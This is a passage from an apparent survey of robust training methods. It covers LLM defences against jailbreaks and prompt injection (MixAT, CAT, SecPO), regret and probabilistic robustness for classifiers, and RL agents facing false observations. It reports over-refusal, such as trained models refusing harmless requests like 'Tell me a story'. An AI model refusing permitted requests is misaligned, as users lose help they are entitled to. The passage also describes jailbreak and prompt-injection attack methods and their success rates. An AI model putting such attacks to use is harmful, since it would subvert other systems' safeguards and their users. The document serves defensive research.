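| Mistral-7B | 75% → 7% | 56% → 12% | 91% → 16% |
| Vicuna-7B | 85% → 13% | 64% → 8% | 77% → 37% |
| Llama-2-7B | 41% → 24% | 24% → 13% | 87% → 68% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71% → 21% | 46% → 15% | 91% → 77% |

The protection seems to come from the perturbations. When Xhonneux and colleagues repeated the training on one model without perturbations, its robustness didn't improve.

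Fu and Wang offer a theory of why this works. They study a simplified model that solves regression problems and has an embedding matrix W. A change of length ρ in an input moves its embedding by at most ρ times the maximum singular value of W, so in this setting a ball of that radius around the embedding covers the attack. They prove an upper bound on the error under attack, and this bound shrinks as the training radius grows. But their attacker makes small continuous changes to the inputs, while a real one swaps or adds whole tokens. The theory therefore doesn't cover the hardest step, which is getting from robustness within a small ball to robustness against a different text.

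Training on a set of text attacks can also protect against attacks outside that set. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) cites theoretical and experimental evidence that training on adversarial suffixes of one length protects against suffixes whose length grows with the square of the training length.

### Putting the ball around other texts

The results look worse when the attacker can choose among several methods. Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025), in *MixAT*, tried seven kinds of attack on each of 40 dangerous requests, including simply asking, and counted a request as broken if any of them worked. They also trained models on persuasive rewordings of dangerous requests, which another language model can produce cheaply. Their main method, MixAT, puts the embedding ball around a reworded request half the time and around the original the other half.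 If R(x) is the set of rewordings of x, the mixed part of the set is

{ x′ + δ : x′ in R(x), ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε }.

A control engineer does something similar when describing the known errors exactly and adding a small ball for whatever the description misses. The table gives results for Zephyr-7B, an open model. "Harmless requests answered" comes from XSTest, a set of 250 harmless requests designed to catch models that refuse too much, and MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge:

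| Training | GCG success | Any attack succeeds | Harmless requests answered | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 85.0% | 100% | 98.8% | 56.2% |
| R2D2 (searched endings) | 0% | 77.5% | 33.6% | 56.1% |
| CAT (embedding ball) | 12.5% | 67.5% | 50.0% | 54.5% |
| Rewordings only | 55.0% | 77.5% | 94.0% | 56.4% |
| Rewordings or ball, separately | 10.0% | 22.5% | 47.2% | 56.1% |
| MixAT | 12.5% | 15.0% | 74.0% | 55.8% |
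| MixAT with some GCG endings | 2.5% | 7.5% | 56.4% | 55.9% |

(The paper's text gives 12.5% for MixAT under any attack, a difference of one request.) R2D2 always stops the attack it was trained on, but at least one other attack succeeds on more than three quarters of the requests. Training on only the rewordings or only the ball leaves many requests open to attack, and training on both protects most of them. MixAT also does better than training on the two sets separately, probably because it includes changes that combine them. Such combined changes had defeated image classifiers trained on the separate sets.

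Training Zephyr with MixAT cost about $11, compared with $20 for CAT and $192 for R2D2. Adding GCG suffixes to a tenth of the examples made MixAT about eight times as expensive. The attacks also have to be updated as the model changes during training. When Dékány and colleagues generated them all in advance using the original model, the share of requests for which at least one attack succeeded rose from 25% to 52.5% on Llama 3 8B.

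### A new attack changes the figures

On Llama 3 8B, the version of MixAT with GCG endings failed on 15% of requests. In a later test with 100 other requests, it failed on 77%, nearly all because of one new attack. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) based this attack on a diffusion language model, which can fill in text before a given passage as well as after it. Given a harmful answer, the model writes natural-sounding prompts that might have led to it. None of the paper's four other attacks succeeded against MixAT on more than 4% of requests. CAT and latent training also did well against those four, but failed on 88% and 94% of requests when the new attack was included.

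Hu and colleagues then trained a model on prompts from the diffusion model, adding embedding perturbations. Its overall failure rate was 36%. This comparison favours their method, because the same technique produced both its training prompts and the prompts in the hardest test. Against GCG and the rewriting attack, the model did slightly worse than MixAT, failing on 8% of requests in each case.

Their most useful result comes from training a model on the diffusion prompts alone, without the norm ball. The new attack succeeded against this model only 23% of the time, but an attack that tries many random variations of a request succeeded 88% of the time. When the embedding perturbations were added to training, the random-variation attack never succeeded. So the diffusion prompts and the perturbations protect against different attacks, and the designer needs both.

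Hu and colleagues set the radius of their ball to infinity and limited only the number of search steps. The ball then contains every text of the same length as the prompt, but the search still reaches only points near where it started.

### Refusing harmless requests

Over-refusal is a natural measure of pessimism, because a model that refuses a harmless request gives up performance to guard against a danger that isn't there. Several of the trained versions of Zephyr are very pessimistic by this measure.

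MMLU scores hardly reflect this. Xhonneux and colleagues explain that researchers usually run such tests without the formatting that marks a conversation, and the refusals appear mainly in conversation. They found that R2D2 would refuse "Tell me a story" but would tell one if asked politely. The dangerous requests in its training data were mostly blunt commands, so it had apparently learned to refuse commands.

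Even tests on harmless requests can give different results. Sheshadri and colleagues report that their latent-trained Llama 3 complied with 99.8% of harmless requests that GPT-4 had written in the style of their dangerous ones. Dékány and colleagues found that the latent-trained Llama 3 released by Sheshadri's group answered only 63.6% of the harmless requests in XSTest. They also had trouble reproducing the method. One of their latent-trained versions of Zephyr scored 22.9% on MMLU, below the 25% expected from random guessing.

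The excess points in the ball may be partly to blame. Training demands a refusal everywhere in the ball around a dangerous request, including at points that mean something harmless or nothing at all. If CAT's refusals were simply the price of robustness, then a model that refuses less should be easier to attack. That isn't always so:

| Model and training | Any attack succeeds | Harmless requests answered |
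|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, CAT | 82.5% | 48.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, rewordings only | 70.0% | 84.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, CAT | 92.5% | 52.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, rewordings only | 85.0% | 71.6% |

On both models, training on text alone does better in both columns. But CAT was trained for 760 steps and the text-only method for 300, which could account for some of CAT's extra refusals. On the larger Qwen2.5-32B, the choice involved a trade-off, because the text-trained model answered 92% of harmless requests but failed on every dangerous one. R2D2, which also trains on text, refuses more than any of them. A set made of real text can still make a model too conservative if the text is too uniform.

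Adding rewordings to the ball doesn't reliably reduce refusals of harmless requests either. Compared with models trained with CAT, those trained with MixAT answered more harmless requests on Zephyr and Qwen2.5-32B, but fewer on Llama 3 and Qwen2.5-14B.

Xhonneux and colleagues found that increasing the ball's radius made a model more robust but less capable, and that the most extreme settings left it robust but useless. Dékány and colleagues adjusted this balance after training by scaling the changes training had made to the model's weights. With those changes at between half and full strength, the MixAT model kept most of its robustness with little loss of ability. Above full strength, it began to refuse far too often.

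Besides causing over-refusal, CAT reduced the share of the models' answers that the judge preferred in Fu and Wang's tests. Their theory implies that robustness suffers when the singular values of the embedding matrix are very large or very small, so they added a penalty on how much those values vary. With the penalty and a lower weight on the attack terms, Vicuna's share of preferred answers rose from 37% to 65%, and GCG succeeded only slightly more often. But on Llama 3.1 8B the share fell from 46% to 30%, so the remedy isn't dependable.

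### Searching text after all

By late 2026, searching real text during training had become practical for at least one problem, prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that an AI agent reads while working for someone else. The right response is easier to define than for a jailbreak, because the agent should do what it would have done without the hidden instructions.

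Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, first tried the method that takes less compute, adding ten adjustable embeddings to each injected instruction. Fixed attacks succeeded against the six versions they tried 2.2% to 7.0% of the time, compared with 1.8% after training on a fixed set of injected texts. One of the two versions with the lowest attack success also reduced the model's score on a hard knowledge test from 46.7% to 25.9%. The trials used one 8-billion-parameter model and no attacks that adapt to the defence, so embeddings might still work with other settings.

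They then had a language model write eight candidate injections for each training example in each of 30 rounds, while a second model scored the results and suggested improvements. Running the searches for a whole batch in parallel kept training to 18 hours on 16 high-end processors. That is still about 170 times the processor time Dékány and colleagues used to train a model of the same size with MixAT, though the data and goals differed.

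The extra computation made a large difference. The table gives the success rate of an unfamiliar attack that could try 800 injections per task:

| Training of Llama 3.1 8B | Attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Fixed injections | 89.1% |
| Searched injections | 29.2% |
| Searched injections and a new loss | 12.3% |

The new loss compares the model with the original model's behaviour on clean inputs, whereas the older loss used the original's behaviour under attack. The model averaged 46.9% on six tests of ordinary ability before training and 47.5% after, so this protection had little effect on general performance.

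Chen and colleagues also reused the injections, with no new search, to train a 27-billion-parameter model. The same attack then succeeded 13.3% of the time, compared with 93.7% after training on fixed injections. Reusing old attacks had worked badly for MixAT, perhaps because its attacks came from the undefended model, while Chen and colleagues' came from a search against a model that improved as the search went on. In a simulated office and travel environment, the attack broke the 27-billion-parameter model on 7 of 80 tasks and OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.5 on 9. Successful attacks on the smaller model cost the attacker an average of about $35 each, compared with $6 after training on fixed injections.

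## 2020–2026: regret and probability as training objectives

Researchers studying stickers, synonyms and reworded requests have changed the uncertainty set but kept the worst-case criterion. Designers can also replace that criterion with regret or a tolerance for rare failures while keeping the same set. Machine-learning researchers have tried both since about 2020, but both are harder to justify against an attacker than they were in control engineering.

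### When regret equals worst-case loss

Regret is the loss of the chosen network minus the loss of a benchmark, so the result depends on what the benchmark may know. Suppose it knows the correct label y and the attacker's change δ. It can then simply answer y, and its loss is zero for every image and every change. For a network with parameters θ,

regret = L(θ, x + δ, y) − 0 = L(θ, x + δ, y).

Minimising the largest regret within the ball is then the same as ordinary adversarial training. The clairvoyant controller in regret-optimal control is a more useful benchmark because even perfect foresight can't reduce the cost of a rough disturbance to zero.

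In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization*, Fiechtner and Blanchet (2025) distinguish two kinds of regret for decisions under an unknown probability distribution. Ex-post regret compares a decision with the best one for each outcome. Ex-ante regret compares the decision's average loss under a distribution with that of the best single decision for that distribution. For a classifier, ex-post regret again equals the loss, because for any given image, some network gives the correct label.

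Regret can therefore change the choice of network only if the benchmark is limited, for example to the best single network for each data distribution or each type of attack. Such a network still makes mistakes because it must label many different images with one set of parameters.

### One network for several attacks

These invented error rates, in per cent, show the effect. Each attack adapts to the network it faces:

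| Network | No attack | Pixel attack | Patch attack | Largest error | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 60 | 98 | 98 | 33 |
| B | 13 | 30 | 80 | 80 | 15 |
| C | 35 | 45 | 65 | 65 | 30 |

The lowest error rates in the three conditions are 5%, 30% and 65%. The minimax rule selects C, whose largest error rate is the smallest. But all three networks fail on most patched images, and C's small advantage there comes with a 35% error rate on ordinary images. Minimax regret selects B, whose error rate is within 15 points of the lowest in every condition.

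An attacker who can choose between pixels and patches will use patches, which make B fail 80% of the time and C 65%. That attacker benefits from errors even when they are unavoidable. The argument for B is better when circumstances determine the type of attack (for instance, when nobody can put a sticker on the object) and the designer doesn't know which circumstances will apply.

Adding network D, a specialist with error rates of 40, 95 and 20, lowers the best error under patches from 65 to 20, although neither rule selects D. The largest regrets become 78 for A, 60 for B, 45 for C and 65 for D, so minimax regret switches from B to C. This is Chernoff's objection in a new setting. The choice between B and C now depends on how much effort someone put into training a network that nobody will use, even if D also shows that patches are easier to resist than anyone thought.

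In *MultiRobustBench*, Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023) use a similar comparison to evaluate networks. They divide a network's accuracy under each attack by the accuracy of the best network for that attack, then report the average or the lowest of these ratios. They tested 16 defended networks against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. Average performance had improved over time, but every network did worse than random guessing against its worst attack.

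Dividing by the best available accuracy can lead to a different choice than subtracting from it. In the table without D, B's accuracy under patches is 20%, or 57% of the best available. C's lowest ratio is 68%, on ordinary images. C therefore has the highest worst-case ratio, although B has the lowest maximum regret.

The same comparison is possible with the CIFAR-10 networks that Maini, Wong and Kolter trained against L∞, L2 and L1 attacks. If unaltered images count as a fourth condition, the network trained with their combined attack has the highest minimum accuracy, 48.0%. Its largest regret is 9.1 points, on unaltered images. The network trained on all three separate attacks has a lower minimum accuracy, 42.5%, but its largest regret is 8.2 points, so it is narrowly better under minimax regret. If unaltered images don't count, the network trained with the combined attack is best under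 both rules, with a largest regret of 2.7 points.

This only ranks existing networks, which were trained for other objectives. As of late 2026, nobody appears to have trained a classifier to minimise regret on the standard Lp benchmarks. The reference accuracies needed to compute regret would be fairly easy to estimate by training one specialist for each attack, as Tramèr and Boneh did. The estimates would be imperfect because a better training method could later produce a stronger specialist and change every classifier's regret.

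### Regret across data distributions

The theory is further along for changes in the data as a whole. Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, consider a model that will face one of several distributions, each of which gives different weights to the kinds of data seen in training. They choose the model f that solves

min over f of [ max over P of (R(P, f) − min over f′ of R(P, f′)) ],

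where R(P, f) is the average loss of f under distribution P.

In their main example, one source always produces the number 0.1 and another produces 0 or 1 with equal probability. The learner must predict either 0.3 or 0.6 for both sources, and the loss is the squared error:

| Prediction | Average loss, constant source | Average loss, random source | Largest loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
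| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

Worst-case training selects 0.6 because the random source has the larger losses. Regret subtracts the 0.25 of unavoidable noise from those losses, as in the coin-forecasting example. Training on regret therefore selects 0.3, which is much better for the constant source and only slightly worse for the random one.

Agarwal and Zhang also give a case where regret seems to choose badly. Three models have average losses of (0, 1), (0.5, 0.9) and (0.51, 0.4) under two distributions. Their largest regrets are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.51, so minimax regret selects the second model. Worst-case training selects the third, whose loss is 0.01 higher under the first distribution but 0.5 lower under the second. Chernoff's objection applies here too, because neither rule selects the first model, yet removing it would make minimax regret switch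 to the third.

They prove that a learner can achieve low regret from a limited sample. Suppose no distribution in the set makes any kind of data more than B times as common as it was in training. With n training examples, the learned model's largest regret then exceeds the lowest possible value by an amount proportional to B/√n. Their algorithm is a game in which an opponent keeps shifting weight towards the distribution with the largest regret while the learner adapts.

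Regret can also make robust training unnecessary. Fiechtner and Blanchet consider all distributions within a certain distance of the training data, measured by how far the data would have to move. For strictly convex quadratic losses and the usual versions of this distance, minimising the average training loss also minimises the largest regret, however large the set of distributions is. For example, if q is a forecast of a single number with true mean m, its regret under squared error is again (q − m)². The possible means lie symmetrically around the mean of the training data, so forecasting that mean minimises the largest regret. Switching to regret may therefore lead back to adversarial training or to ordinary training, depending on the benchmark and the loss.

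With other losses, regret can make a decision bolder. In one of Fiechtner and Blanchet's examples, a seller buys newspapers at 0.1 and sells them at 2, and demand is about 100. The seller orders 116.6 papers under ordinary training and 111.5 under worst-case training. The larger order earns more under most of the normal distributions in the set. They argue that greater uncertainty can justify even larger orders for such a product, because running out costs the seller much more than a few unsold papers.

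They also prove that computing a decision's largest regret is NP-hard for some simple piecewise-linear losses, even though the worst-case loss is easy to compute for the same problems. Regret is harder to compute because its benchmark has to be re-optimised for every distribution.

*Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* (2026) uses an easier benchmark, the best robust decision for each size of uncertainty set. An exact and manageable calculation exists if there are finitely many sizes and the ordinary robust problem is easy to solve. For image classifiers, this would mean comparing one network with the best network trained at each radius. Designers would not have to commit to a single radius, but the ordinary robust problem is already hard for a deep network.

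### Agents that receive false observations

Researchers have applied regret most directly in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to collect rewards. *Regret-based Defense in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Belaire, Varakantham and colleagues, 2023) describes a defense against an attacker who alters what the agent observes, for example by slightly shifting the apparent position of a nearby car on a simulated highway. The true state stays within an L∞ ball around the observation.

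They define regret as a policy's reward without the attacker minus its reward with the attacker. Savage's regret instead compares a choice with the best alternative. A car that always stays parked earns the same poor reward with or without an attacker, so its regret is zero under their definition but would be large under Savage's.

Their agents minimise an approximation of regret that needs no simulated attacker. It is the sum over time of the difference between an action's reward if the observation is correct and the lowest reward for that action in any nearby state. These agents tend to avoid situations where a small misperception would greatly reduce their reward, for instance by leaving more room around other cars. Because this can reduce performance when nobody attacks, one version also weighs ordinary reward against regret.

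These are average scores on the highway task. The "learned attacker" is a separate agent trained to minimise the score of the one under attack:

| Agent | No attack | Learned attacker | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no defence | 22.8 | 13.6 | 15.2 |
| CARRL, worst-case | 24.4 | 4.9 | 12.4 |
| WocaR, worst-case | 21.5 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| RADIAL, penalises changes of action | 28.6 | 2.4 | 15.0 |
| RAD-DRN, regret | 24.9 | 22.7 | 18.8 |
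| RAD-PPO, regret | 21.0 | 20.6 | 20.0 |

The regret-based agents perform far better under attack. Part of RAD-PPO's advantage may come from PPO, its underlying learning algorithm, because undefended PPO also beats the three older defences when facing the learned attacker. PPO can't explain the result for RAD-DRN, which uses a different algorithm. The differences are much smaller in simulated robot tasks. On a walking task, RAD-PPO scored 3,922 against an attack that tries to change the robot's actions as much as possible, compared with 3,928 for WocaR and 3,895 for RADIAL.

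Another highway test distinguishes how often attacks succeed from how much they lower an agent's score. The attacker struck only at well-chosen moments. Without attacks, every agent scored about 22. Attacks changed RADIAL's action 5% of the time, and its score fell to 4.2. They changed the action of RAD-CHT, another regret-based agent, 60% of the time, but it still scored 20.1. An image classifier cannot limit the damage in a similar way, because each wrong label is a complete failure.

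Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2024), in *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL*, later dropped the word "regret" for this quantity. Their agent keeps a probability for each possible true state, updates these probabilities from what it observes, and averages over them. The older method assumed the worst nearby state at every step, which made it partly a worst-case method. They also discuss a rival defence that does minimise regret, by switching among ready-made policies, but it needs 800 complete runs against the attacker to adapt, which is too many for a self-driving car.

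Other work uses regret to choose the tasks an agent trains on. In 2020 Michael Dennis and colleagues proposed a program that generates the tasks on which an agent's regret is largest, so that the agent practises on tasks that are hard for it but possible. Here the uncertainty is about which task the agent will face, and nobody alters its inputs. In 2024 Michael Beukman and colleagues pointed out that learning can stall if the largest regret can't be reduced further, even though the agent could still improve on other tasks. The helicopter controller in the section on control had a similar fault.

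*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) applies the method to agents that learn the wrong goal. A simulated mouse that always finds cheese in the same corner during training may learn to go to the corner instead of the cheese. If the cheese is somewhere else, the mouse has large regret, because another policy would have found it. Maximin may not detect the fault, because if the set includes a maze where no mouse can reach the cheese, every policy has the same worst result.

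### Robustness to most changes

The probabilistic approach leaves out the benchmark and relaxes the word "every". Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, draw the change δ at random, usually uniformly from the Lp ball, and allow the network to fail on a small fraction ρ of changes. For each image, let u be the smallest number that satisfies

probability that L(θ, x + δ, y) > u is at most ρ.

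Probabilistically robust learning minimises the average of u over the images, whereas adversarial training uses the largest loss in the ball in place of u. Because u is hard to optimise directly, the algorithm draws random changes to each image and trains the network to reduce the average loss over roughly the worst fraction ρ of them. A smaller ρ makes the network more resistant to attacks but lowers its accuracy on unmodified images.

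Robey and colleagues prove that, for two overlapping clouds of points and a linear classifier, this kind of robustness barely reduces accuracy when the inputs have many dimensions. Their formula also suggests that it protects against very little. The classifier is affected only by movement in one direction. An attacker who can move the input by up to ε in L2 distance moves it the whole distance in that direction, while a random change spreads its movement over all the dimensions. With 3,072 dimensions, as in a CIFAR-10 photograph, 99% of random changes move the input less than about 0.04ε towards the other class. Even if the designer tolerates only one failure in a million, the classifier only has to withstand a movement of less than 0.09ε.

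The results for CIFAR-10, with an L∞ ball of radius 8/255, fit this picture. The last column is the share of test images that a network labels correctly under at least 99% of random changes:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Correct under 99% of random changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4% | 1.3% | 79.2% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 84.4% | 47.1% | 82.3% |
| Probabilistic, ρ > 0 | 93.8% | 0.7% | 88.6% |

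The probabilistic method keeps nearly all the clean accuracy and does best against random noise, but PGD defeats it almost completely. For at least 87% of the test images, the network withstood 99% of random changes and PGD still found one that fooled it. If gradients point towards a failure, an attacker can follow them to it, however rare it is among random changes. Random attempts can also succeed if the attacker makes enough of them. When 1% of changes cause an error, 100 independent attempts have a 63% chance of finding one.

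Plant errors aren't chosen to trigger rare failures, so a control engineer can reasonably accept a small risk. The same reasoning applies to a classifier whose images come from a camera with a noisy sensor.

### Whether random noise needs its own method

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, compared 13 training methods on 229 networks and concluded that adversarial training usually protects against random noise as well. They suggest, cautiously, that separate methods may have limited practical use. These are some of their results for one network design on CIFAR-10. The fifth column multiplies the fourth by clean accuracy to estimate the share of all images that a network labels correctly under at least 99% of random changes:

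| Training | Clean | AutoAttack | Withstand 99% of noise, share of correct images | Same, share of all images | Still correct under four times the noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 0% | 89.8% | 85.2% | 47.1% |
| Random noise | 94.2% | 0% | 94.9% | 89.4% | 70.5% |
| Worst fraction of random noise | 89.9% | 0% | 92.6% | 83.2% | 68.3% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.8% | 46.3% | 98.0% | 82.2% | 94.9% |

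The method of Robey and colleagues is in the third row. Which method ranks best depends on whether one counts images that a network gets wrong even without added noise. PRBench excludes these images and criticises Robey and colleagues for including them. Adversarial training is best when they are excluded, but when all images count it is last, and adding random noise during training is best.

Dividing the last column of Robey and colleagues' table by clean accuracy reverses the ranking in the same way, giving about 98% for adversarial training and 94% for their own method. This isolates the effect of noise by leaving out errors the networks make without it. But someone choosing a network for a camera cares about every wrong answer, so the share of all images is more useful.

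The last column of the PRBench table is a better argument for adversarial training, which does best when the noise is four times as strong as expected, even after allowing for its lower clean accuracy. PRBench also tested other noise distributions. With Gaussian test noise at this higher strength, a network trained on Gaussian noise stayed correct on 70% of the images it had labelled correctly without noise, compared with 92% for adversarial training. A designer who is unsure how strong the noise will be may therefore prefer the worst-case method even if nobody will attack.

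Robey and colleagues describe their method as needing considerably less computation than adversarial training, but in the PRBench comparison it took 61 seconds per pass through the data, compared with 30 for adversarial training. Another method in the comparison, AT-PR, searches for the adversarial example with the widest surrounding region of errors and trains on it. It reached 86.4% clean accuracy and 44.0% under AutoAttack, both close to adversarial training's results, but took 160 seconds per pass.

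More recent work still gives up some robustness to attacks in exchange for robustness to random noise. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) draws adversarial examples at random, favoring those that are close to the original image and cause a high loss. It then gives less weight to the examples with the highest losses. On CIFAR-10, the resulting network stayed correct under the strongest random noise tested 80.6% of the time, compared with 77.0% for adversarial training, but its accuracy under the PGD attack was 32.5%, compared with 45.8%.

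They attribute much of the gain to the weights, but their own tests make this doubtful. Without the weights, the same network was still correct under noise 79.8% of the time. In the practical version, an example's weight is proportional to exp(−βL), where L is its loss, and they suggest a β of 0.001. An example with a loss of 10 then counts only 1% less than one with a loss of zero, so the random choice of examples probably accounts for most of the difference.
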